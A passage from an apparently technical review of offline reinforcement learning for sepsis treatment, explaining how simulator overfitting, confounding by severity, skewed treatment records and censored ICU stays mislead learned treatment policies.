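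In a small artificial example, Khetarpal and colleagues found that more weight on $P^0$ led to better policies and allowed the program to plan further ahead. But in that example $P^0$ was the true average, which nobody knows for sepsis. Researchers could estimate it using data from other hospitals, but differences in their patients or practices would also affect the simulator.

### Planning less far ahead

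A policy is also easier to overfit when the program plans far ahead. The discount factor sets how far, with 0.9 giving a horizon of roughly 10 steps and 0.99 roughly 100. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish the discount factor that defines the real goal, $\gamma$, from the one the program uses for planning, $\check\gamma$. They show that planning with a $\check\gamma$ smaller than $\gamma$ can produce a better policy, even when the policy is judged by $\gamma$.

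The argument depends on how many policies could be optimal. When the discount factor $\check\gamma$ is 0, only the immediate reward matters. If the rewards are known and there are no ties, a single policy is best, and errors in the transition table can't change the choice. As $\check\gamma$ rises, the next states matter more, and different transition tables make different policies optimal. The set of candidates never shrinks, and it eventually includes nearly every policy. A longer horizon therefore leaves more policies that could look best because of chance patterns in the data.

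Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, restate the resulting bound on how much value the policy can lose compared with the true optimum:

$$\text{loss} \le R_{\max}\,(H-h) + 2R_{\max}\,h^2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2KN/\delta)}{2n}}$$

$H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is the real horizon in steps, and $h = 1/(1-\check\gamma)$ is the planning horizon. $R_{\max}$ is the largest single-step reward, $K$ is the number of state-action pairs, and $n$ is the number of observations of each pair. $N$ is the number of policies that could be optimal at $\check\gamma$. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$.

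The term before the plus sign is the loss from short-sighted planning. It is zero when $\check\gamma$ equals $\gamma$ and grows as the planning horizon gets shorter. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $\check\gamma$ is 0.9, the term is 90 times $R_{\max}$, while the highest possible return is 100 times $R_{\max}$.

The term after the plus sign is the loss caused by errors in the model. It shrinks as $n$ grows but increases with $\check\gamma$, because more policies could be optimal and errors build up over more steps. The factor $2h^2$ alone rises from 200 at $\check\gamma = 0.9$ to 20,000 at $\check\gamma = 0.99$. The term before the plus sign falls as $\check\gamma$ increases, so the sum can be lowest at an intermediate value. More data reduce only the loss from model errors, so the best $\check\gamma$ moves towards $\gamma$ as the dataset grows.

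Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems with 10 states and two actions. They fitted a model to between 5 and 50 short sequences of random actions, planned with different values of the discount factor $\check\gamma$, and evaluated each policy in the true problem with a discount factor of 0.99. On average, the best $\check\gamma$ was well below 0.99 at every sample size, and it rose with the amount of data. Raising $\check\gamma$, which lengthens the planning horizon, kept improving performance inside the fitted model even after performance in the true problem had begun to fall.

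The bound explains this pattern but is far too loose to use for choosing $\check\gamma$. When Arumugam and colleagues calculated it for the same kind of problem, the best value under the bound was $\check\gamma = 0$ with fewer than 50,000 observations for each combination of state and action, and the full 0.99 with more than 900,000. The replicated AI Clinician has about 14 observations per combination. The bound also assumes that every combination has the same number of observations, but the surgical patient's two treatments had 6 and 161.

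Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing $\check\gamma$ by cross-validation, which means fitting a model to part of the data, planning in it, and scoring the resulting policy in a second model fitted to the rest. In their experiments, this came close to the best fixed value at each sample size. They warn, however, that the second model also comes from limited data and may contain too little randomness, which can make a short-sighted policy look better than it is.

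A short horizon is especially harmful in sepsis because the reward usually comes at the end of the stay. At $\check\gamma = 0$, a program rewarded only for survival would value all treatments equally unless the stay might end at the next step. Intermediate values distort the choice by favoring earlier rewards. At 0.9, a reward of 100 for survival is worth 100 if it comes now and about 25 if it comes 13 steps later. At 0.99, the later reward is still worth 88. Shortening the horizon to reduce overfitting could therefore push the policy further toward quick discharge. Rewarding improvement during the stay would reduce this problem.

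Later work gives some reason to accept these drawbacks. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2024) points out that the original bound ignores how much actions affect the next state. When they affect it little, a short horizon loses little. The paper's results also favour shorter horizons when the recorded state leaves out part of the true situation. Sepsis records often omit relevant information, such as the cancer patient's tumour.

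Arumugam and colleagues propose another way to limit overfitting. The program plans as if a fixed share of its future actions will be random, so a plan that works only through one exact sequence of lucky steps loses much of its value. In the random problems, a moderate share worked best, and the best share fell as the data increased. The drawback for a hospital is that the policy would be designed around dosing errors that doctors don't intend to make.

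### Avoiding bad outcomes through unrecorded sequences

A policy can also score well by choosing treatments that have no bad outcomes in the records because nobody tried them. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill, 2022) gives an example that resembles a decision about surgery. The safe option ends immediately, with equal chances of +1 and −1, so its expected value is 0. The risky option has a 50 per cent chance of ending immediately with +1. Otherwise it leads to a long series of further operations that ends with −5 whatever the surgeon does. The safe option is better, since the risky option has an expected value of −2 (the paper gives −1.5).

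The error comes from importance sampling, which estimates a policy's value from the records without a simulator. It weights each patient by how closely the policy's choices match the treatment that patient actually received. If the policy is deterministic, a patient whose treatment differs from the policy's choice at any step gets a weight of zero.

Suppose a policy takes the risky option and then follows a sequence of operations that no patient in the records had. Every patient with a result of −5 gets a weight of zero. The patients who got +1 immediately still count, because they never reached the later operations. The basic version of the method gives the policy a value of about +0.5, and a common version that rescales the weights to sum to one gives it +1. Both estimates make the risky option seem better than the safe one because they leave out the −5 results.

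It is easy to find treatment sequences that no patient in a small dataset received, because the number of possible sequences grows rapidly with each step. Two choices at each of ten steps give 1,024 sequences. The sepsis grid has 25 actions at each four-hour step, which gives 390,625 sequences in 16 hours, while the replicated AI Clinician used data from only about 20,000 stays.

A learned simulator can avoid this particular error because it predicts one step at a time, so it can combine steps from different patients and predict that all the later operations end badly. But Liu et al. show that it also fails if the example includes a third option that leads to the same recorded state as the safe one but always ends in −5. The recorded state doesn't show which option a patient received, so the simulator averages the results. If the records contain equal numbers of both, the safe option appears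 to be worth −2.5, which is worse than the risky option's −2. This error comes from missing information in the state, and more records of the same kind would not remove it.

The proposed remedy restricts the policy to "eligible" actions. For each patient, the program looks for recorded patients with similar measurements and allows only treatments that at least one of them received. As the dataset grows, the restriction loosens until it permits every treatment that clinicians sometimes use.

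Liu and colleagues tested this in a simulator of brain tumour growth, where they could measure each policy's true value on a scale from 0 for random treatment to 100 for the best known policy. With some of the relevant information hidden from the program, their eligible-actions method scored 95.9, and its estimated value was close to the true one. A method that required a minimum probability under the clinicians' policy scored 77.0, and its estimated value was 16 points too high. When the program had complete information, the eligible-actions method scored 89.5, while a method that penalises poorly recorded actions reached almost 100. Restricting the eligible actions is therefore a disadvantage when the state already contains everything relevant.

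Among 14,971 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, the method had an estimated survival score of 92.3, compared with 81.1 for the clinicians. This is weaker evidence than the tumour experiment, because the score comes from the same type of estimate that was misleading in the surgical example. The rule also would not have prevented the surgical patient's recommendation, because it allows any treatment that at least one similar patient received, and six patients similar to her had received the recommended one.

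## Why the policy settles on a few treatments

Giving nearly every patient the same treatment is a different fault from choosing rare treatments that happened to have good outcomes. In the rebuilt AI Clinician, different treatments had good outcomes by chance in different states, so the recommendations varied even where they were wrong. Kiani and colleagues trained a policy with a reward only at the end of the stay, and its recommendations clustered around a single action.

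A policy can settle on a few treatments because treatment hardly affects the simulated patients, because a few treatments dominate the records, or because the reward gives little reason to vary treatment. Confounding can also cause this by making it look best to leave patients untreated.

### Simulators that barely respond to treatment

Most of a patient's measurements change little within a few hours, so a simulator can predict the next state well by nearly copying the current one. *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026) fitted a simulator to MIMIC-IV records in six-hour steps. Over short periods, repeating each patient's last measurement was a relatively strong forecast. Removing treatments from the simulator lowered its score for predicting admission to intensive care from 0.891 to 0.801,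 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But its score for predicting sepsis was 0.786 with treatments and 0.789 without them, so a good sepsis score doesn't show that a simulator uses the treatments.

The problem is worse when doctors nearly always make the same choice in a given state. Suppose a vasopressor raises blood pressure by 10 mmHg and doctors give it to a share $p$ of the patients in one state. Knowing who received it reduces the mean squared prediction error by

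$$p(1-p)\times 10^2$$

which is 25 if half the patients received the drug but only about 2 if 2 per cent did. If blood pressure also varies for other reasons with a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, the remaining error is 225. A network that ignores the rarely used drug then increases its error by less than 1 per cent, and training does little to correct it.

Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, describe the extreme case. Averaged over the treatments that the behaviour policy $\pi$ chooses, the next state follows

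$$T^{\pi}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t)=\sum_a T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a)\,\pi(a\mid s_t)$$

where $T$ gives the true probabilities. Where $\pi$ nearly always picks the same action, a model can fit the records by learning this average and ignoring the action. Nam and colleagues found this in a task where an agent pushes a block to a target. Whenever the agent was far from the block, the recorded actions moved it closer. The trained model responded less to the action in those situations, and it failed when the new task was to avoid the block.

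Ordinary training can produce the same result in other designs. In *UWM-JEPA* (2026), the part of the model that depended on the action was about 3 per cent as large as the part that did not. The recorded course already includes the effect of the action, so a model can reproduce that course without learning what the action did.

Sometimes the equations themselves limit the response. Lee and colleagues' simulator predicts the next state as

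$$\hat z_{t+1}=z_t+F(z_t,a_t)\,(z_t-z_{t-1})$$

where $z_t$ is a compressed description of the patient and $F$ depends on the patient and the treatment. If the patient has been stable, the last bracket is zero and no treatment can change the prediction. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding a separate term for the treatment. This is a badly specified model rather than an overfitted one, and more patients would not fix it.

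A weak response leads to a single treatment when small errors decide the choice. Suppose the estimated value of each treatment is

$$Q(s,a)=V(s)+\varepsilon(a)$$

where $V(s)$ depends only on the patient and $\varepsilon(a)$ is a small error that depends only on the treatment. The policy picks the treatment with the largest $\varepsilon(a)$, which is the same for everyone. An error worth a tenth of a percentage point of survival is enough. Overfitting may determine which treatment wins, but it can do so only because the simulator shows almost no real difference between them.

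This may explain why the two sepsis simulators failed differently. A neural network uses the same parameters for all patients, so its errors tend to make the same treatment look best for all of them. A counting simulator estimates each state separately, so its errors make different treatments look best in different states. Kiani and colleagues don't report how much their predictions changed when they swapped one treatment for another, which would have tested this explanation.

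*Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation* (2020) gives an example of nearly equal values in sepsis, using 12,991 patient courses and 1,000 states. In one state, all treatments had about the same expected result, and the study suggests choosing the one with the lowest risk of side effects. That is sensible if the treatments are equivalent, but a model whose predictions don't depend on treatment would also give them equal values. The study's method also tests whether a change from the doctors' choice is statistically justified. With these data it hardly ever was, so the policy stayed close to what doctors did.

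A simulator that is insensitive to treatment can also make withholding it look safe. Fan and colleagues point out that a model without explicit actions describes how patients fared under the care they received, not how the disease progresses untreated. If the real patients recovered on vasopressors and the simulator ignores those drugs, its simulated patients may recover even when the policy withholds them.

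### Measuring the response

To measure sensitivity, researchers can change the action and compare the change in the prediction with the change in reality. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, define the error as

$$AP=\frac{\lVert\hat\Delta-\Delta\rVert}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

where $\Delta$ is the true change in outcome and $\hat\Delta$ the predicted one. A model that ignores the action predicts no change and scores 1.

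One study trained robot models on 100,000 interactions each. One model used only successful demonstrations, and another used similar demonstrations with random noise added to the actions. The two predicted the next state about equally well, but the one trained with noise was about 16 per cent better at predicting the effect of a changed action in one task and 48 per cent better in another. Measuring only next-state accuracy would have missed this difference. Testing the effect of a changed action requires returning to exactly the same starting point and trying another action, which is possible in a simulated robot task but not with a patient.

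Lee and colleagues instead paired treated patients with similar untreated ones, simulated giving the untreated patients the drug, and compared the simulated changes with the recorded differences between the groups. In MIMIC-IV, the average correlation was 0.40 when the simulated and recorded treatments were of the same type and 0.25 when they were of different types. The simulator therefore responds to treatment and, to some extent, to the type of treatment. Lee and colleagues warn that these responses are not causal effects. If the matching missed a difference in severity, the simulated and recorded responses could agree because both contain the same confounding.

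### Records dominated by a few treatments

Even a simulator that responds to treatment needs examples of different treatments. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021), Liu, Greenstein and colleagues note that their system can't recommend vasopressors in a state where no doctor gave them. Some of a policy's apparent agreement with doctors therefore only reflects a lack of alternatives in the records.

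Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, tried to correct the imbalance by resampling the records. One of their two datasets covered 1,302,461 clinic visits by 71,863 people with type 2 diabetes, with 13 possible treatment decisions. Doctors made the most common decision at 64 per cent of visits and the least common at 0.01 per cent. They left treatment unchanged at 51.2 per cent of visits where blood sugar was above target. The other dataset had 18,923 intensive-care stays for sepsis and the usual 25 actions. The most common action, at 27.1 per cent, was the lowest dose range of both treatments.

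Their policies came from conservative Q-learning (CQL), a model-free method that lowers the estimated value of treatments the records seldom support. This reduces the risk from unfamiliar treatments but can also push the policy towards whatever doctors did most often. For each state and treatment, training minimises a penalty that, after resampling, is

$$\alpha\,Q(s,a)\,\bigl[\mu(a\mid s)-w_a\,\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\bigr]$$

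alongside the usual prediction error. Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, $\mu$ favours treatments with high estimated values, and $\pi_\beta$ is how often doctors chose each treatment. The weight $w_a$ is the factor by which resampling changes a treatment's share of the records. A larger $w_a$ reduces the penalty on a rare treatment.

Nambiar and colleagues compared three ways to resample. Undersampling limits each common treatment to a multiple of the average number of records per treatment, and oversampling repeats records of rare treatments until they reach a multiple of that average. The combined method gives every treatment the average number of records. All three methods leave the outcomes recorded after each treatment the same, apart from random variation in the sampling.

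They trained each policy three times and estimated its value by weighted importance sampling, which relies on patients whose doctors made similar choices. The averages were:

| | Diabetes: agreement with doctors | Diabetes: estimated value | Sepsis: agreement with doctors | Sepsis: estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 100% | −6.74 | 100% | 0.095 |
| CQL, $\alpha=1$ | 62.5% | 3.65 | 30.1% | 0.175 |
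| CQL, $\alpha=0.1$ | 50.7% | 5.53 | 31.3% | 0.203 |
| CQL, undersampling | 43.6% | 5.08 | 28.0% | 0.191 |
| CQL, oversampling | 61.5% | 4.07 | 28.5% | 0.180 |
| CQL, both | 41.3% | 5.72 | 25.3% | 0.210 |

The case for resampling is stronger in diabetes, where there is a medical reason to think the most common choice is often wrong. When blood sugar was above target, the combined method recommended stronger treatment at 76.1 per cent of visits, compared with 37.8 per cent for CQL at $\alpha=1$. But it also broke more safety rules. Compliance with a rule against starting one class of drug in patients over 70 fell from 98.7 to 93.1 per cent.

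The sepsis evidence is weak. Survival earned +1 and death −1, so the gain of 0.035 over CQL at $\alpha=1$ corresponds to less than 2 percentage points of survival. The combined method's results had a standard deviation of 0.035 across training runs, which is as large as the gain. Weakening the penalty to $\alpha=0.1$ without resampling gave almost the same estimated value. Resampling did make the recommendations more varied, including more of the highest doses.

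Repeating records adds no information about a rare treatment. In the diabetes training data, the combined method multiplied the share of the rarest decision by 776, so fewer than a hundred visits counted as about 60,000. In the sepsis data, the largest weight was 23.7. At that weight, the surgical patient's six predecessors, who happened to survive, would count as about 142 survivors and easily pass a minimum count of 20. In a counting simulator, resampling by treatment would leave the estimated survival rate for those patients unchanged, because it multiplies survivors and deaths by the same factor. Resampling could help a neural network fit rare treatments better, but Nambiar and colleagues did not use a simulator, so their results don't show that it does.

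Another approach uses data on common treatment combinations to help estimate the effects of rare ones. *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2023) estimates separate contributions for fluids and vasopressors and adds them. This requires five values for each treatment instead of one for each of the 25 combinations. In sepsis, the resulting policy had a higher estimated value than one trained on the combinations, at the same effective sample size. However, adding the contributions can be inaccurate when the effect of one treatment depends on the dose of the other.

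### Rewards that favour one treatment

A reward given only at the end makes small differences between treatments hard to learn. With Kiani and colleagues' reward of +15 for survival and −15 for death, a dose that raises the chance of survival by half a percentage point adds only 0.15 to the expected reward. Under their organ-function reward, one step of clear improvement can bring a reward of about 1.65, eleven times as much.

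A reward given only at the end can't fully explain why the policy settles on a few treatments. If the simulator correctly predicted who benefits from which dose, the best policy would still treat patients differently. The AI Clinician also used a reward based only on survival, and its recommendations varied widely.

A penalty on treatment intensity favours the mildest option more directly. In Kiani and colleagues' version, the reward was +1,000 points for survival and −1,000 for death. If the penalty for a stronger treatment is 10 points per step higher than for the mildest one, using it for 13 steps adds 130 points to the penalty. The stronger treatment must raise the chance of survival by 6.5 percentage points to offset that. In a simulator where treatment barely changes outcomes, no drug will appear to do so, and the policy will choose the mildest option for every patient.

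Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) argued in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the AI Clinician needed rewards during the patient's stay. They rebuilt the method with one-hour steps, using 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors, and examined the doses it recommended for one patient. Between hours 20 and 35, this patient's mean arterial pressure was often below the recommended 65 mmHg, but the policy recommended no treatment. Jeter and colleagues thought that rewarding only 90-day survival prevented the system from learning how these drugs relate to blood pressure.

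Komorowski and colleagues replied that this was a different model trained on different patients. They also found the case odd, because the patient's doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in the vasopressor. They defended the survival reward by citing trials in which the choice of blood pressure target made no difference to mortality, and evidence that improving short-term measurements can worsen long-term survival.

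The point about the reward is a good one, since survival is what matters to patients. However, a simulator should learn how vasopressors affect blood pressure regardless of the policy's reward. If it also learned how low pressure affects survival, a policy rewarded only for survival would treat low pressure when doing so improved survival. If the policy generally failed to do this, that would suggest a fault in the simulator or confounding, as well as a problem with the reward, but one patient isn't enough to show a general failure.

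Liu, Greenstein and colleagues tested an intermediate reward on 21,189 sepsis stays, rewarding each fall in a patient's predicted risk of death in addition to rewarding survival. With this added reward, the average recommended amount of fluid fell from 485 to 419 mL per four hours. They judged 64.0 per cent of doctors' choices significantly worse than the policy's, down from 69.9 per cent. They take the closer agreement as a sign that the reward resembles doctors' aims. That agreement doesn't show that more patients would survive, since a policy can improve a risk score or a lactate reading without improving survival.

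### Why giving no drugs can look best

Confounding by severity can make "never treating" look like a good policy, as Ji and colleagues point out. In an invented example, 1,000 patients have the same recorded state, but 800 are mildly ill and 200 severely ill, and the records don't show which. A drug reduces the risk of death by a fifth in both groups.

| | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given the drug | Deaths |
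|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 100 | 4 (4%) | 700 | 35 (5%) |
| Severely ill | 180 | 72 (40%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| All, as recorded | 280 | 76 (27.1%) | 720 | 45 (6.25%) |

A simulator fitted to the bottom row will predict that the drug more than quadruples the risk of death. The best policy in that simulator is to give nobody the drug, with a predicted death rate of 6.25 per cent, compared with 12.1 per cent under the doctors' treatment. In fact, 14 per cent would die if nobody received the drug and 11.2 per cent if everyone did.

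More patients of the same kind would not help. In the recorded totals, mortality differs by about 21 percentage points between treated and untreated patients, with a standard error of 2.8. A hundred times as many patients would reduce the standard error to 0.28 but leave the difference at about 21, so the simulator would fit the records very well and still give the wrong advice.

Jeter and colleagues noticed a sign of this problem in the original AI Clinician study. That study's researchers had built 500 versions of the model and estimated the value of several policies in each. In most versions, giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' treatment. Jeter and colleagues blamed a dataset in which about two thirds of patients never received vasopressors, together with an evaluation method that favoured simple decisions on stable patients.

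Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the score for giving no drugs was misleading. To score that policy, the evaluation discards patients who received any drug, which leaves only the healthiest. In the invented example, it would use the 720 untreated patients and ignore the other 280. They denied that the same bias explained the AI Clinician's high score. A strong bias towards untreated patients, they argued, would have led their policy to recommend no drugs, but it recommended higher vasopressor doses than doctors gave on average. This is good evidence that the policy had not collapsed into "never treat", but weaker evidence that its score was accurate, since a policy can recommend drugs and still score too high when the evaluation leaves out difficult cases.

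Researchers can reduce confounding by separating patients who differ in severity. In the invented example, comparing treated and untreated patients within each group would reveal the drug's benefit. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues tried to do this by grouping patients into states according to the combinations of measurements most closely related to treatment, death and the stage of sepsis. They also included the previous 12 hours of treatment. In the states with the most septic shock, this brought the typical vasopressor doses for patients with and without shock closer together, which suggests that the states captured more of what doctors had considered. Even so, the estimated value of a policy of no vasopressors and minimal fluids did not differ significantly from that of the doctors' policy, so some confounding probably remained.

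Dividing patients into finer groups also leaves fewer patients in each comparison. Only 20 of the severely ill patients in the example went untreated, so their death rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points, larger than the drug's true benefit of 10 points. Reducing confounding this way increases the risk of overfitting. More data would then help, but only because the records now include severity.

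### Forcing more variety

A direct way to make a policy more varied is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading its choices across treatments. With a bonus of strength $\beta$, the best policy chooses each treatment with probability

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

If the simulator gives all 25 treatments nearly the same value, the policy chooses each with a probability of about 4 per cent. Simulated patients would then receive a vasopressor in about 80 per cent of steps, far more often than real patients do. The policy would stop repeating one action but choose almost at random. Nambiar and colleagues' version of CQL also contains an entropy term, but that term spreads the penalty $\mu$ across treatments rather than rewarding a varied policy.

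Other methods change the simulator's training so that actions matter more. *Enhancing Policy Learning with World-Action Model* (Han and Yilmaz, 2026) trains the model to predict the action as well as the next observation, so the model has to retain information about the action. *ActSWM* (2026), designed for open-world games, trains the model to keep the results of different actions distinct and to predict changes from which a fixed component can recover the action.

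A model trained on hospital records could meet these requirements by learning that patients on vasopressors are severely ill. The simulator in the invented example already responds strongly to treatment, predicting 27.1 per cent mortality with the drug and 6.25 per cent without it. Making it more sensitive to treatment would not correct the direction of the effect.

*Learning What Actions Change* (2026) uses small, known perturbations of a robot's commands to train a model on their effects. It warns that this additional training goal can worsen the model's fit to the data, because the policy controlling the robot had information about the scene that the model lacked. Doctors also see things that the records omit, but they don't add known perturbations to their doses, so hospital records lack the information this method uses to separate a drug's effect from the reason for giving it.

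## Why simulated hospital stays end too early

In the AI Clinician's data, the average recorded course lasted 14.42 four-hour steps, or a little over two days. Kiani and colleagues' simulated patients left far sooner under all three rewards, and some of Ji and colleagues' left within four hours. Stays can end too early because the simulator gives every patient too high a chance of leaving at each step, or because the policy chooses treatments after which the simulator wrongly ends the stay.

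### What 97 per cent accuracy can hide

Kiani and colleagues' termination model was 97.3 per cent accurate. In 15-step stays, about 67 of every 1,000 steps are endings, so always predicting that the stay continues would be about 93 per cent accurate. The model would make about 27 errors in those 1,000 steps. If they were all missed endings, it would miss 40 per cent of endings. If they were all false endings, each stay would have a 2.9 per cent chance of ending too soon at every step before its true end.

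That small chance accumulates over 14 steps, so a third of the patients would leave too soon, and the average stay would fall from 15 steps to about 12. This error is noticeable, but it doesn't produce stays of a few hours.

Stays can be much shorter if the errors are concentrated in a few places. Suppose the chance of a false ending is 40 per cent in one recorded step out of twenty and 1 per cent in the rest. The average is still about 3 per cent. But a policy that can reproduce the combination of state and treatment with the 40 per cent chance at every step will shorten the average stay to 2.5 steps, or ten hours. Accuracy on recorded patients won't reveal this, because their doctors rarely chose that combination.

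Experiments outside medicine suggest that endings are especially hard to predict. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) compared two simulators of ScienceWorld, a text-based game about science tasks. One stayed fixed while the policy trained, and the other kept learning from the real game. The fixed simulator's share of exactly correct predictions fell from 81 to 68 per cent during training. It predicted only about half of the steps that ended an episode, while the updated simulator predicted 73 to 75 per cent of them. A hospital simulator is like the fixed one because researchers can't try each new policy on patients and record what happens.

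Many researchers avoid the problem by giving the training program the true rule for when an episode ends, but nobody has such a rule for intensive-care stays. In *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Lower Expectile Q-Learning* (2024), replacing the true rule with a learned one lowered the total score from 461.8 to 232.6. In the datasets with few recorded endings, the total fell from 233.2 to 66.8.

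### Why an early ending can pay

Suppose the outcome model gives a patient an 85 per cent chance of survival, and the reward is +15 for survival and −15 for death. Ending the stay now is worth

$$0.85\times 15-0.15\times 15=10.5$$

on average. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same outcome 13 steps later is worth

$$10.5\times 0.99^{13}\approx 9.2$$

Thirteen more steps of treatment would be worth as much as leaving now only if they raised the chance of survival to about 90 per cent.

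The incentive is reversed for the sickest patients. If the predicted chance of survival is 30 per cent, ending the stay now is worth −6, while ending it 13 steps later is worth about −5.3, so the policy scores higher by postponing a probable death. Neither incentive exists without discounting. Kiani and colleagues don't state their discount factor, so the size of the incentive in their simulator is unknown.

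The organ-function reward also favored longer stays for some patients. A fall in lactate can add up to 2 points in a step, whereas delaying a reward of 10.5 by one step reduces it by only about 0.1. The stays were still very short, which suggests that the termination model was ending them regardless of the effect on reward, although the policy may have found no treatment that lowered lactate.

Running the clinicians' own policy in the simulator separates the two causes more directly. Nobody trained that policy to score well there, so if stays still end too early, the simulator must be the cause.

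### Records that stop after 20 steps

Ji and colleagues compared simulated and recorded lengths of stay using their rebuilt AI Clinician, starting the simulated patients from the same mix of states as the training records. The recorded lengths roughly followed a bell curve, whereas in the simulation short stays were the most common and longer stays became steadily rarer. Simulated stays were therefore ending early before any policy had been optimised.

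Ji and colleagues trace the early endings to the data processing. The AI Clinician's code cuts every record at 20 steps. Some patients are still in intensive care at that point, so the code adds an ending to their records. It moves each of them to one of two final states, "alive after 90 days" or "dead within 90 days", and gives the corresponding reward. Ji and colleagues call this "censoring with terminal rewards". The outcome is correct, because the database shows who was alive after 90 days, but it is recorded too early.

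A counting simulator's states don't include the step number, so it can't learn that these artificial endings happen only at step 20. It learns only how often patients in a given state left at the next step, and therefore spreads the endings over earlier steps too. Ji and colleagues give the example of patients who are critically ill and on aggressive treatment at step 20. Their doctors would go on trying to stabilise them, but the processed data show their stays ending at once. As a result, the simulator gives other critically ill patients a moderate chance of leaving at once, even at the start of their stay.

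An extreme case shows the size of the effect. If every recorded stay lasts exactly 20 steps, one step in 20 is an ending, and a simulator that ignores time will give each patient a constant 5 per cent chance of leaving. The share of patients who leave within five steps is then

$$1-0.95^5\approx 23\%$$

although no real patient left that early. After ten steps, 40 per cent have gone. At the other extreme, 36 per cent are still there after step 20.

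Ji and colleagues found the same pattern in the sepsis data. At each step, they compared the predicted chance that a stay still in the records would end immediately with the share of those stays that did. The prediction was too high on average before step 20 and far too low at step 20, where every remaining record ends.

### Why the average length looks right

In the extreme case, simulated stays still last 20 steps on average because the very long ones offset the very short ones. Komorowski and colleagues had used averages to defend the AI Clinician's simulator. They reported a close match in average length of stay and a simulated mortality of 22.47 per cent under the clinicians' policy, compared with 22.5 per cent in the data. Ji and colleagues point out that averages can match even when the distributions differ.

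A counting simulator will match the real average length of stay and death rate almost automatically, even if it ends stays at the wrong times. In the records, every patient who enters a state also leaves it, either for another state or because the stay ends, and the simulator copies the proportions who go each way. If it starts with the same mix of patients and follows the clinicians' policy, it will on average send the same number of patients through each state as in the records, so the average length of stay and death rate will match too. The match is exact if the researchers exclude no treatments.

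Komorowski and colleagues' own figures contain a sign of the problem. They simulated 1,000 batches of 2,500 patients and report a standard deviation of 0.23 steps, which appears to describe the batch averages. Individual stays would then have a standard deviation of about

$$0.23\times\sqrt{2500}=11.5\text{ steps}$$

compared with 3.75 in the data. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since the recorded stays can't exceed the time limit and the simulated ones can. But a spread three times too large fits Ji and colleagues' finding of many very short stays.

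The ICU-Sepsis benchmark has a different fault, because even its average stay is too short. Choudhary and colleagues report an average of 9.22 steps under the clinicians' policy and 9.45 under random treatment, compared with 13.27 in the data. Without discounting, shorter stays don't earn more reward under either policy, so they must come from the simulator. Censoring with terminal rewards can't explain the low average, since it changes when stays end but not their average length. Excluding rare treatments could lower the average, but reducing the cut-off from 20 observations to 5 raised it only to 9.8. Choudhary and colleagues don't identify another cause.

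### Leaving while still on a vasopressor

Two of the surgical patient's simulated courses ended within four hours of a large vasopressor dose. Ji and colleagues checked how common such endings were among patients who survived for 90 days:

| Stays of 90-day survivors | On a vasopressor at the end | On a large dose at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded, discharged before the time limit (8,271) | 4.9% | 2.6% |
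| Recorded, cut off at the time limit (1,714) | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| Simulated discharges | 52.8% | 31.2% |

Ji and colleagues suggest that censoring is partly responsible, because patients whose records were cut off were more likely to be on the drug. But censoring can't be responsible for much, because the two recorded groups together give 5.8 per cent, about a ninth of the simulated figure.

The policy's preference for vasopressors may explain more. If the drug had no effect on a patient's chance of leaving, the share who left while taking it would match the share of steps in which the policy gave it. A policy that gave a vasopressor in half of the steps would then produce a figure close to 52.8 per cent without exploiting the simulator. Ji and colleagues don't report how often the simulated patients received the drug, so it's unclear whether the policy also learned that patients leave sooner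 on it.

In either case, researchers could add weaning to the simulator by requiring at least one step without a vasopressor before discharge. With four-hour steps, this would also rule out some real discharges, because the data include only the highest dose in each step.

### How much of this is overfitting

Stays in Ji and colleagues' simulator end early mainly because the model is badly specified. The records mislabel the time limit as the end of a stay, and the states omit the information needed to detect that limit. Data from ten times as many patients, processed in the same way, would produce the same distribution of stay lengths.

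Overfitting can add to the problem for rare treatments. Suppose patients have a 7 per cent chance of leaving at each step, whatever treatment they receive. If six patients received a rare treatment, there is a 35 per cent chance that at least one of them left at that step. The simulator would then estimate the chance of leaving after that treatment at 17 per cent or more. A policy that gains from early endings will tend to pick treatments with these inflated estimates. Chance has much less effect on the estimate for a state as a whole, because the average state has more than 350 recorded steps.

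Ji and colleagues' explanation doesn't directly apply to the 2019 simulator, because that simulator's termination model received the step number. Even if its training records also stopped at a time limit, the model could have learned that such endings come late. The remaining explanations are that the termination model overfitted, or that it fails on simulated patients unlike any in the records.

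Two comparisons would help decide between these explanations, but Kiani and colleagues report neither. If the model predicted endings well for its training patients but badly for new ones, it had overfitted. If it predicted them well for new recorded patients but ended simulated stays too early at the same step numbers, the simulated states or treatments were probably the cause.

### Stays that never end

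Simulated stays can also fail to end. In *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning*, Böck, Malle and colleagues (2022) used a method that estimates the whole range of returns that may follow a treatment, instead of only the average. They built counting simulators with one-hour steps, and some of the simulated patients kept returning to states they had already visited, so their episodes never ended.

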